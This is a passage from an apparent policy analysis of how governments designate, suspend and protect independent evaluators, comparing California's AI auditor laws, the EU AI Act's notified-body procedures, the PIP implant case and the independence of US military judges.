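Most of these describe conduct that an investigator could establish from records. The fifth is much broader, and it is as open to abuse as the removal grounds in *Bowsher v. Synar*. A developer that dislikes an IVO's finding can always call it incompetent. The IVO could use the word "reasonably" to contest that, but only if somebody independent hears the argument, and SB 813 does not guarantee a hearing. It does not guarantee notice either, which AB 1405 does. The agency will decide whether a suspension can precede a finding, how long it can last and whether anyone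 reviews it.

The agency must publish its "requirements or criteria". The July text also expressly required it to publish procedures, but legislators removed that word in August. Unless the agency publishes its procedures anyway, an organisation could apply for designation without knowing how it might lose that status.

An IVO that lost its designation could keep auditing while it stayed on the registry, but it would lose the state's recognition of its expertise, which may matter a great deal to clients. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, evidence that the company was audited under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer an auditor whose standing a court will respect.

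The company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An August draft defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company. The enacted criteria still rule out operational and management dependence but omit financial dependence. A ban on result-based fees would not reduce the risk of being candid in the hypothetical $2 million contract, where the fee was already fixed and the evaluator stood to lose the work.

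The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill partly because it saw too few objective qualifications for IVOs. The group has an interest in the outcome, since IVOs would assess some of its members, and it would rather have companies conduct impact assessments than commission outside audits. But it is right that the bill requires no minimum experience, no record of comparable work, no recognised accreditation and no independent validation of applicants' methods. The agency could add such requirements itself, and any weakness it accepts at designation would have to be dealt with later through the suspension procedures.

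### The commission that California abandoned

The overseer proposed in SB 813 changed several times. A 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. By January 2026, the bill instead proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission under the Government Operations Agency, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June, it had moved the proposed commission to an agency responsible for business regulation and consumer protection.

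In the July version, the commission would have seven members serving four-year terms. The Governor would appoint four of them, representing a larger AI business, a smaller one, academia and the accounting profession. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint someone from civil society, the Senate Rules Committee would appoint a representative of workers, and the Attorney General or a delegate would be the seventh member. The Governor originally had five appointments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author gave the Legislature two appointments after Encode, an advocacy group, objected to one branch having so much influence.

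The commission would have written the procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. It would have had to consider five grounds, which the enacted list keeps almost word for word, with a later addition on cybersecurity. The larger change is that the July procedures covered every registered auditor, whereas the enacted ones cover only IVOs. When legislators dropped the commission, ordinary auditors also lost the possibility of a penalty milder than removal.

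A commission with three separate appointing authorities would have been harder for one politician to direct than an agency is. But two of its seven members would have come from AI businesses and helped write the rules for suspending auditors of such businesses. SB 813 still gives companies some input, since the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but these groups can only advise.

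Amendments of 24 August removed the commission from SB 813, but the public record does not explain why. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists only the removal of "contingency language", apparently the clause that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the amendments on 25 August without attributing a reason to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. When Newsom signed the bill, McNerney's office described a voluntary framework under the agency in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* and did not mention a commission.

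The Chamber of Commerce had argued in the summer that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's analyst suggested in response more agency staff or specialised working groups. The enacted law resembles that suggestion, so the objection may well have been decisive, but nobody involved appears to have said so publicly.

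### Who oversees the overseer

Both California laws give power over auditors to an agency whose secretary answers to the Governor. Voters can therefore hold the Governor responsible for how the agency uses that power, in line with Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But a governor who wanted to please an AI company could also press the secretary about removing a particular auditor, and neither law forbids this. The Legislature receives an annual report from each IVO on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding. It has no part in individual cases, so the courts are the most likely outside check on a particular decision.

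Illinois took the opposite approach to California. SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and provide the materials reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor must name its personnel, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain its methods, and the lead auditor signs the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written before the governor signed the bill, described no registry, licence or disciplinary body. Officials who read a careless audit can question the developer's compliance, but the developer still decides whether to hire that auditor again.

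The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, would combine compulsory audits with a licensing authority. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to unredacted materials, staff and records. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict rules, and suspend or revoke the licenses of those that broke the law, or otherwise discipline them. The Center would also receive and review the audits, a power missing from AB 1405, so it could notice without waiting for a complaint that an IVO never finds anything wrong.

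The draft would concentrate power in the Center, which would set the rules for IVOs, judge their work and punish them. If it sits within the executive branch, as the existing Center of that name does, the President could probably dismiss its head at will after *Slaughter*. An IVO that lost its licence would presumably challenge the decision in federal court.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who can stop the auditor's work | Who is above that body |
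|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (registered auditors) | The client | The Government Operations Agency, by removal after notice | The Governor; probably the courts |
| SB 813 (IVOs) | The client, if it wants one | The same agency can suspend or end designation, but not the right to audit | The Governor; probably the courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else | Nobody in that role |
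| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The federal Center, by suspension or revocation | The President, probably; the courts |

More state arrangements may follow. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 813, pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and to Connecticut's pilot, and was concerned that developers would face conflicting standards. Separate state systems may also make discipline harder, because an IVO that one state suspends could keep operating in another, and California's registration form would not reveal the suspension.

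### Competition between auditors

In every row of the table, the company under audit chooses its auditor, much as banks chose their credit-rating agencies before 2008. Suppose Larkfield reports serious departures from a developer's safety framework, and a rival firm has a reputation for finding fewer. If the developer hires the rival the next year, nobody has broken AB 1405 and Larkfield has nothing to contest.

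SB 813's supporters thought that if the state decided what auditors measured, auditors could compete on price and technique but not by applying weaker standards. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised a "flexible, market-based" system in which California would set the outcomes and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, similarly supported having a commission write and update the standards and separate auditors apply them. It argued that standards written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

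This is a reasonable answer to the credit-rating comparison, but the two groups were defending the July bill. The August amendments removed both the state's duty to develop standards and the commission that would have written them. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. The criteria and procedures that the agency writes before 2028 will therefore largely determine whether a lenient IVO can prosper. Companies that benefited from leniency are unlikely to complain about it, but the agency could inspect a sample of past reports to compare how often different IVOs find problems at similar companies.

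## The European Union's rules for suspending assessment bodies

California's agency has yet to write its procedures for suspending an IVO, but the European Union already has such procedures in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. They apply to notified bodies, which are private organisations that a member state designates to assess certain high-risk AI systems before sale. They are called "notified" because the state then notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the other member states of the designation. If a system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. A developer that needs a certificate may not sell the system in the EU without one, so a notified body's finding has far more force than a report from METR or Apollo.

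Most high-risk systems do not go to a notified body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, assesses its own product. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied the EU's technical standards, and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for biometric systems to December 2027 and for AI in these products to August 2028.

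Member states have probably notified very few bodies under the Act so far, and possibly none. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendments cited delays in designating assessment bodies. The final regulation also refers to the "delayed establishment" of national assessment frameworks but gives no number. The definitive count is in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. A low count would be unsurprising, because bodies that already inspect products have until 28 January 2028 to apply. Until then, they can assess the AI in those products if their existing notification shows that they are independent and competent.

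### Designation and duties

Each member state has at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. *Article 28*, published by the European Commission, protects the authority's independence by requiring it to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it oversees and barring it from selling consultancy or doing the same work as they do. The officials who assess an applicant also may not decide whether to designate it. This leaves the decision to a colleague who is new to the file, since an assessor who has spent months with an applicant may be reluctant to admit that the time was wasted. The rule covers decisions "relating to the notification" of a body, which probably includes suspension.

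An applicant specifies what it wants to assess using a list of codes added by the 2026 amendments. For example, one code covers emotion recognition, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The codes also allow milder discipline, since an authority could take away one code and leave the others. Other member states and the Commission have either two weeks or two months to object to a new notification, depending on whether the applicant is accredited.

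According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be impartial, keep information confidential and carry liability insurance. They must be independent of the developer whose system they assess and, in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, of other companies in the supply chain. The same paragraph of the Act also requires independence from the developer's competitors. *Article 31* therefore avoids the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's rule on control.

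Notified bodies must also tell the notifying authority which certificates they issue, refuse, suspend or withdraw, according to SpringLex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024). Unlike California's agency, the authority therefore does not have to rely on complaints.

These rules mostly treat independence as a matter of people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that it also has a technical side, because an automated evaluator built on the same underlying model as the system it tests will tend to miss the same faults. They adapt a formula from survey statistics:

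Number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of automated evaluators and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, ten evaluators are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and adding more would never bring the equivalent above two. A notifying authority could reasonably doubt the competence of a body that relied heavily on such tools.

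### Who assigns the work

Developers normally choose and pay their notified body, as companies in California choose and pay their auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank this arrangement below one in which someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor.

The 2026 amendments created a partial exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, is now responsible for outside assessments of some high-risk systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those in regulated products, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, and the developer pays the body directly. This arrangement resembles the version of the hypothetical $2 million contract in which an independent body assigned the work and the evaluator lost nothing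 by being candid.

The Commission can also stop delegated work faster than anyone can stop an ordinary assessment. If a notified body does not perform a delegated task adequately, the Commission may withdraw the task "with immediate effect". The provision does not mention notice or a hearing. The body keeps its designation and can continue to work for other clients, so a withdrawal harms it much less than a suspension would.

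### Investigation and suspension

The main procedure in *Article 36*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins when the notifying authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its obligations. The information could come from an employee, a client, a rival or the authority's own monitoring. The authority must then investigate without delay, tell the body about the objections and let it respond. Article 36 does not specify a standard of proof, a deadline for the investigation or a right to an oral hearing.

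If the authority concludes that the body has failed to meet its requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A restriction narrows what the body may assess. The authority therefore has milder options than California's agency, which can only remove an ordinary registered auditor.

Article 36 provides for suspension only after the authority has reached a conclusion, not as an interim measure. Under the Act, a body can therefore keep issuing certificates while the authority investigates, even if it is accused of issuing them without doing the tests. AB 1405 has the same weakness, although in the EU, national law may provide emergency powers.

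Article 36 uses the same procedure to review a body's fitness and its conduct. A body that has lost its specialists goes through the same process as one that has falsified its tests, although the authority would probably withdraw the designation only for the falsified tests. Review of the merits is separate under Article 44, which says a developer must be able to appeal a refused certificate. The developer can therefore get the finding reconsidered without challenging the body's fitness.

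### When the member state does not act

A notifying authority may be reluctant to suspend a body that employs people in its own country. Other member states share the risk, because a certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them. *Article 37* therefore requires the European Commission to investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence or its compliance with its duties. The notifying authority must give the Commission its information on the body on request.

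If the Commission finds that the body does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to correct the problem, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the notification. If the state does not, the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. It must first submit its draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives, who can block it by a large enough majority.

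Article 37 sets no deadline for the member state, so a government could delay by promising improvements. It also does not repeat the body's right to be heard, although the general right to good administration in EU law probably provides that right. A body that the Commission suspended could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, while one that its own country suspended would have to use the national courts.

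### A hypothetical suspension

Suppose Larkfield opens an Irish company, which Ireland designates to assess emotion-recognition systems, and the company certifies 40 of them. On 1 March 2029 a former employee tells the Irish authority that Larkfield has been skipping tests. The authority puts the allegation to Larkfield and considers its reply. It concludes that Larkfield issued six certificates without the necessary tests, and that both of its biometrics specialists have since resigned. On 1 June it suspends the designation and informs the Commission and the other member states.

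The six certificates have no grace period. The authority orders Larkfield to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable time and informs the authorities in the developers' home countries, which must act if the systems pose a risk to the public.

The other 34 certificates remain valid during the suspension if the authority does one of two things. It can confirm within a month that they present no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for Larkfield to correct the problems. Or it can confirm that Larkfield will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension, and state whether Larkfield can still monitor the existing ones. If Larkfield cannot, each developer has three months to find another notified body to take over temporarily.

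In this example, Larkfield fails to hire new specialists, and the authority withdraws its designation on 1 December. The 34 certificates then remain valid only if the authority in each developer's country confirms that there is no risk and another notified body accepts immediate responsibility for the system. The main dates are as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | The authority suspends Larkfield's designation |
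| 11 June 2029 | Last day for Larkfield to inform the developers |
| 1 July 2029 | Last day for the authority to confirm that the 34 certificates present no risk |
| 1 September 2029 | The authority's report on the certificates is due; last day for developers to arrange a temporary replacement, if they need one |
| 1 December 2029 | The authority withdraws the designation |
| 1 September 2030 | The 34 certificates expire unless a national authority extends them |
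| 1 December 2030 | Last day for the new notified body to complete its assessment |

The new body has twelve months to finish its assessment, but the certificates are valid for only nine. National authorities can extend them by three months at a time, so one extension covers the remaining three months.

The hardest condition to meet may be finding a replacement. If no other notified body is designated for emotion recognition, 34 developers lose their certificates because of Larkfield's failings. An authority that foresees this has a reason to overlook those failings, especially in the first years, when few bodies exist.

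### The PIP breast-implant fraud

Medical devices have had notified bodies since the 1990s, and the Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) case showed how little those bodies might check. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants by 2010, when French regulators discovered the fraud.

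TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice described TÜV Rheinland's role in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

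The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. It left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Such lawsuits can compensate patients, but they do not determine whether an assessor should keep its authority, and TÜV Rheinland remained a notified body.

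In response, the EU began joint inspections in 2013, in which experts from other member states and the Commission joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. The inspections were voluntary until a regulation made them compulsory that September. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 within about five years. Some lost their designation or gave it up under scrutiny, but others merged or left because stricter rules were coming, so not all of those that disappeared were unfit.

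The reform also showed that tighter control can reduce assessment capacity. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for recertifying older devices, partly because the remaining notified bodies could not handle the work. The rules are still developing, and in May 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) set uniform procedures and quality-management requirements for these bodies.

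The AI Act has no general requirement for joint inspections. Bodies that assess AI in medical devices may still face them, because the 2026 amendments let such a body go through a single assessment under both the AI Act and the medical device rules. A body that assesses only biometric systems would normally deal only with its own country's inspectors, as TÜV Rheinland did before the scandal.

### Evaluators of general-purpose models

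The rules on notified bodies do not cover people who evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company can release such a model in the EU without a notified body's certificate.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself under Article 92 of the Act, and it may appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to provide access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The experts therefore depend much less on the developer's goodwill than METR did at Anthropic.

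The Act has no equivalent of Article 36 for these experts. Because the Commission appoints them, it could presumably end an appointment under the terms of the contract, and it could decline to reappoint a troublesome expert without giving a reason. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems it supervises, again with no procedure for suspending them.

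External evaluators under the EU's voluntary code of practice are separate from these assessment bodies. The code excuses a company from external evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company chooses the evaluator, and no public authority designates it or has power under the Act to suspend it. The company could still suspend the evaluator in practice.

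The AI Office can intervene only indirectly, by asking whether the developer has kept its commitments. For instance, if an evaluator working under the code were negotiating for a job with the developer, the AI Office could tell the developer that the evaluation was not independent. The developer would then decide whether to replace the evaluator.

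## Military judges in the United States

An American military judge is in a similar position to an evaluator embedded in an AI company, because the judge works for the organisation that brings the case. Military judges are commissioned officers, and their superiors decide their promotions and next postings. A court-martial, the military's criminal trial, takes place only if a convening authority, usually a senior commander, convenes it. The convening authority also selects the panel members, who act as the jury, and normally decides whether to send the charges to trial, although independent military prosecutors now make that decision for murder, sexual assault and some other serious offences.

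Suppose Commander Hale, a Navy judge, excludes a confession because investigators obtained it improperly. The case against a sailor collapses, infuriating the admiral who convened the court. If the admiral also wrote Hale's annual evaluation, other judges would soon learn that excluding a confession could hurt their careers. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute that governs these trials, bars the admiral from writing that evaluation. It gives most of the authority over judges to each service's most senior lawyer, the Judge Advocate General (JAG).

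### Protection from commanders

Congress created the office of military judge in 1968, but until a 1983 amendment the convening authority still formally assigned the judge to the trial. Under the current Article 26, as printed in the U.S. Code, the Judge Advocate General certifies officers as qualified to be judges and designates them for trials. Neither the convening authority nor anyone on that commander's staff may prepare or review a report on how well a judge performs in court. A 2016 reform removed an exception to this ban for trials convened by the President or by the civilian secretary who runs the service.

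The same reform requires judges' assignments to last for "appropriate minimum periods". Article 26 leaves the length of those periods, and any exceptions, to presidential regulations. A minimum tour protects Hale from a sudden transfer, but she will still need another posting when it ends. That posting may be with a commander, because judging is usually one stage in a military lawyer's career. The Heritage Foundation's *The 2015 Report of the Military Justice Review Group* (2016) gives the example of a certified judge whom the JAG assigns to advise a fleet commander.

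Article 37 bans unlawful command influence, meaning pressure from military authorities on the people involved in a trial. Its clauses appear in the Military Justice Review Panel's *Ensuring Office of the Special Trial Counsel Prosecutorial Independence* (2025), a report to Congress by a statutory panel of experts. Commanders and convening authorities may not censure, reprimand or admonish a judge over a verdict, a sentence or anything else the judge does in the case. A broader clause forbids anyone subject to the code from coercing a court-martial or influencing it by unauthorised means. Another clause bars them from considering someone's performance as a panel member when writing evaluations or deciding on promotions. That clause doesn't mention judges, so the courts have had to extend its protection to them by inference.

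Article 37 is weaker against civilian leaders. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can convene courts-martial, so the ban on reprimands applies to them. The two broader clauses cover only people subject to the code, which excludes civilians unless they are military retirees. For this reason, in the case of Bowe Bergdahl, a soldier convicted of desertion, a court held that a U.S. senator could commit unlawful influence because he was a retired naval officer. The Military Justice Review Panel recommended extending both clauses to the service secretaries, the Secretary of Defense, the Vice President and the President.

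Articles 26 and 37 restrict what superiors may do about a judge's rulings, but the services also need a way to deal with an incompetent or corrupt judge. The U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court's *United States v. Mitchell* (1993) recounts how Congress came to provide one. In the late 1980s the Defense Department's inspector general began investigating an anonymous allegation that someone had improperly influenced the Navy's appellate judges in a controversial case, and intended to examine how the judges had reached their decision. In 1988 the Court of Military Appeals, then the highest military court, ordered the inspector general to stop because such an inquiry would itself threaten the judges' independence. It suggested a commission of judges instead.

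Congress responded with Article 6a, which requires the President to prescribe procedures for investigating and resolving questions about a military judge's fitness. The President must make the procedures as uniform as practicable across the services and send them to the House and Senate armed services committees.

### From complaint to disposition

Those procedures are in Rule 109 of the Department of Defense's *Rules for Courts-Martial*. Anyone may complain about a judge, and a news report can also be the basis for a complaint. The admiral may therefore complain about Hale. Suppose he alleges that she misread the law on confessions and that she twice came to court drunk.

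The JAG, or someone the JAG designates, screens the complaint. The designee should have judicial experience and may be the service's chief trial judge. The screener asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to misconduct or unfitness. According to the discussion printed with the rule, a judge's erroneous decisions are not subject to investigation and belong in the appeals process. The allegation about the confession therefore goes no further, but the one about drinking leads to an inquiry.

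This only partly separates a merits review from a review of the judge. The exclusion appears only in the discussion, which does not have the force of the rule. The discussion also recommends reading "unfitness" broadly to include incompetence. If Hale misread the same law in ten trials, the admiral could present the ten errors as evidence of incompetence, and Rule 109 has no guidance on how the screener should treat such a complaint.

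An allegation that passes the screening can go through the following stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Test | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inquiry | The JAG's designee or an appointed investigator, if practicable senior to the judge and with judicial experience | Misconduct or unfitness is more likely than not | Dismissal; counselling, an admonition or a reprimand; referral to the JAG |
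| Ethics commission (optional) | At least three people chosen by the JAG, who should include someone with experience as a military judge | Normally an opinion on whether the judge committed misconduct or is unfit | A recommendation, if the JAG wants one |
| Final decision | The JAG | Clear and convincing evidence, with written findings, for anything beyond minor discipline | Dismissal; further inquiry; referral to another agency; professional discipline, up to indefinite suspension from practice in military courts |

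Hale is entitled to notice and a chance to respond during the initial inquiry, and again before the JAG makes a final decision. The rising standard of proof also protects her, since weak evidence may justify a reprimand but not ending her career as a judge. Misconduct and unfitness go through the same procedure, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

The JAG can suspend Hale from judicial duties much earlier, while an inquiry is still pending. Rule 109 sets no standard of proof for this interim suspension and does not require a hearing first. It sets no maximum length either, although the investigators must act with "reasonable promptness". The power is useful if a judge comes to court drunk. But if the JAG suspended Hale because the admiral was angry about the confession, she could lose all her current cases before anyone had tested the evidence.

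In the Navy, the eCFR's *Complaint Processing Procedures* require an official called the Rules Counsel to approve any inquiry into judicial conduct and notify the JAG before it begins. The Rules Counsel for Navy and Marine Corps judges is normally the department's chief judge, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. An experienced judge therefore normally screens an angry commander's complaint before any inquiry, though the JAG may appoint a different officer for a particular case.

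The JAG's decision is final, and Rule 109 allows no appeal, although the JAG may later shorten or lift a suspension for good cause. The JAG can also avoid the rule's protections by reassigning a judge, because the rule's discussion says that reassignment under the service's ordinary regulations does not count as discipline. The JAG could therefore move Hale to a desk job without giving her a hearing or proving anything against her. This would in effect suspend her, and her best protection against it would be the minimum tour.

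### Four challenges in court

Convicted service members have argued several times that a judge with so little job security cannot give them a fair trial. The courts have rejected that argument, but their rulings have clarified the limits on the Judge Advocate General.

*United States v. Mabe* (1991) concerned pressure from within the judiciary. The Navy's chief trial judge had written a letter expressing concern about lenient sentences. Earlier decisions had condemned using evaluations to punish panel members and witnesses for their part in a trial. In *Mabe*, the Court of Military Appeals held that the same principle protects judges at least as strongly. Article 26 forbids the admiral to evaluate judges, but a supervising judge may still do so. The supervising judge may not use the evaluation to punish a judge for a verdict or sentence.

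The difficulty with *Mabe* is that its ban depends on the supervisor's motive. At the time, Navy and Marine Corps evaluation forms graded qualities such as judgement, cooperation and loyalty. A supervisor who disliked a judge's sentences could lower one of those grades without mentioning the sentences.

The next challenge, *United States v. Graf* (United States Court of Military Appeals, 1992), was about tenure. A sailor was charged with offenses including conspiracy to commit espionage. When his lawyer questioned the judge before the trial, the judge said he expected to serve about three years but agreed that nothing prevented "Washington" from moving him sooner. He also said he had never heard of a judge being reassigned because of a ruling. The lawyer objected that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a judge with a fixed term.

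The government conceded that military judges served at the JAG's pleasure. The United States Court of Military Appeals accepted that due process requires an independent judge but held that Articles 26 and 37 provide enough independence without a fixed term. It added that a JAG violates both articles by transferring a judge or withdrawing a judge's certification because of disagreement with the judge's verdicts or sentences. The *Mitchell* opinion later cited this limit.

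A fixed term would still protect judges better than this limit does. If Hale had a five-year term, an early transfer would be improper whatever the reason. Under *Graf*, she would have to show that the JAG moved her because of her rulings, and the JAG is unlikely to put that reason in a transfer order. Graf's lawyers could cite Canada's Supreme Court, which had found that year that a military trial judge without secure tenure was not independent enough.

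In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), an appeal by two Marines, the U.S. Supreme Court held without dissent that due process does not require fixed terms for military judges. Chief Justice William Rehnquist applied a test that defers heavily to Congress on military matters. Under that test, due process requires fixed terms only if the arguments for them are so extraordinarily weighty that they overcome the balance Congress has struck. He noted that courts-martial had operated for more than two centuries without tenured judges. He also reasoned that Congress had protected judges' independence by placing them under Judge Advocates General, who have no interest in the outcome of a particular trial, and by giving a court of civilians the final say within the military system.

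Rehnquist's point about the JAGs is open to challenge. A JAG may not care whether one sailor goes to prison, but may care a great deal about a category of cases, especially if Congress is angry about how the military handles them. *United States v. Barry* (2018), which the Military Justice Review Panel cites, concerned a sailor convicted of sexual assault. The admiral considering whether to approve the conviction had doubts about it. The Navy's deputy JAG advised him not to "put a target on his back" by disapproving it, given the political pressure over sexual assault. The military's highest court found unlawful influence and dismissed the case permanently. The deputy JAG had pressured a commander, not a judge, but the case shows that a JAG's office can have a strong interest in a verdict.

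### Who rates the appellate judges

In *Mitchell*, decided the year before *Weiss*, a sailor convicted of theft and other offences argued that the Navy's appellate judges could not review his case fairly because the JAG signed their fitness reports, which were used for promotions and assignments. The JAG answered to the Secretary of the Navy for the efficient running of military justice, which the sailor argued gave the JAG an interest in preserving convictions.

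The way the reports were prepared supported his argument. An assistant to the JAG usually drafted them. The assistant also oversaw the office that advised the JAG on criminal law policy, and supervised the appellate lawyers for both sides. The reports ranked officers against one another, and the three Marine judges were in the same group as the assistant, so the assistant could be drafting a report on a judge while competing with that judge for a higher place.

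The U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court nevertheless upheld the system. It agreed that basing a judge's report on the judge's decisions would undermine independence, but it found adequate assurances against this. The law forbade the practice, the court presumed that the JAG knew and followed the law, and the JAG had a duty to protect the judges' independence. The court also expected judges to resist any pressure. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the result in 1994.

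The sailor had some evidence of retaliation against judges. A retired Marine appellate judge swore that he had received mediocre performance reports after helping to overturn convictions in several prominent cases. He then failed to win promotion to colonel. Two senior officers disputed his suggestion that the decisions were the cause. The court declined to resolve the dispute because even the judge's account was consistent with many other explanations.

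This reasoning makes retaliation very hard to prove. The court observed that "retribution by fitness report need not be blatant to be effective", since a slightly lower grade could end an officer's chances of promotion, and it thought that the procedures for correcting an unfair report might not catch such subtle changes. It therefore relied on the integrity of the JAG and the judges. The judges were also ruling on their own independence, and a finding that they lacked it would have cast doubt on every case before them. None of this proves that the JAG had punished anyone, but it is hard to tell whether he had when the system depends on presumed good faith.

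### The dismissals of 2025

The JAG, or someone the JAG chooses, is the answer to nearly all of the five questions for a military judge. The JAG's organisation assigns the judge's work and rates it. The JAG can suspend the judge at once and makes the final decision on unfitness, and Rule 109 provides no appeal. In Canada, by contrast, a committee of judges handles inquiries into military judges. An advantage of the American system is that an experienced lawyer outside the convening authority's command is in charge. But the system protects judges from political pressure only if the JAG can resist that pressure.

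In February 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General (JAGs) of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's JAG had recently retired early, leaving an acting successor. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, reports that Hegseth explained the dismissals by calling the officers potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Hegseth also complained that a small, insulated group of officers had been choosing the JAGs from among themselves, and said he wanted a broader range of candidates.

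The government has a serious argument for its position. JAGs are legal advisers to civilian leaders who answer to an elected President, and those leaders need to trust their advisers. The military itself describes its lawyers as advisers to commanders, who make the decisions. Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the removal power in *Trump v. Slaughter* also lends support to the government's position.

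But the argument concerns the JAGs' work as advisers, and they also manage the military's judges. Neither of Hegseth's reasons concerned a trial, and West does not claim that he dismissed the JAGs to change a ruling. The risk is to later cases. Suppose Hale excludes a confession in a case that the Secretary of Defense has discussed on television. Her JAG knows what happened to two predecessors, and may find it safer to give her a middling report or a new posting. The Secretary would not have to contact Hale or even mention her to the JAG. *Bowsher v. Synar* called this effect "here-and-now subservience", and it would reach Hale through the JAG, who is supposed to protect her.

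The successors in the Army and the Air Force came from the National Guard. They held two-star rank, as did the Marine general who took over the Navy post in August 2025. Their predecessors had held three stars. West argues that the lower rank matters because senior officers may leave a two-star general out of important meetings. Being left out would mainly affect the JAGs' work as advisers, but a lower-ranking JAG may also find it harder to defend a judge against a four-star commander.

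### Proposals for protecting the JAGs

Congress has responded with one measure, a requirement in its defence policy act for 2026 that the Secretary of Defense notify Congress, and give a reason, within five days after a JAG's removal takes effect. For inspectors general, the law requires notice before the removal. The new rule makes dismissals more visible, but Congress can object only after the JAG has gone. The rule also does not limit the reasons the Secretary may give, so "roadblocks" would presumably still be acceptable.

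West proposes going further by allowing removal only for good cause, which would require the Secretary to identify a failing other than unwelcome legal advice. This protection would probably face a constitutional challenge after *Slaughter*, and the President's role as commander in chief might make it harder to defend for a general than for a trade commissioner.

West also wants Congress to give each JAG sole authority over personnel decisions about the service's lawyers. This would stop a civilian secretary from moving Hale, but it would increase the JAG's control over her, the kind of control the sailors objected to in *Graf* and *Mitchell*. A judge would be better or worse off depending on whether her JAG resists political pressure.

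A more modest option would give JAGs some of the procedural protection that judges already have. The Military Justice Review Panel made a similar recommendation for the services' new chief prosecutors after the Secretary of the Army removed the first one in December 2023. The Secretary had learned of a decade-old email in which the prosecutor criticised the military's response to sexual assault and dismissed the principle of civilian control. The panel took no view on whether the removal was right, but was troubled by the apparent lack of procedure. It unanimously recommended notice and a hearing, and cited Rule 109 as a model. A hearing would not stop a President determined to remove a JAG, but the government would have to state its reasons and hear a reply while the JAG was still in office.

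The same panel suggested that Congress consider placing the chief prosecutors under the JAGs instead of the service secretaries, partly because the secretaries are political appointees who may have no legal training. It sent Congress that advice on 17 January 2025, about five weeks before Hegseth dismissed two of the JAGs.

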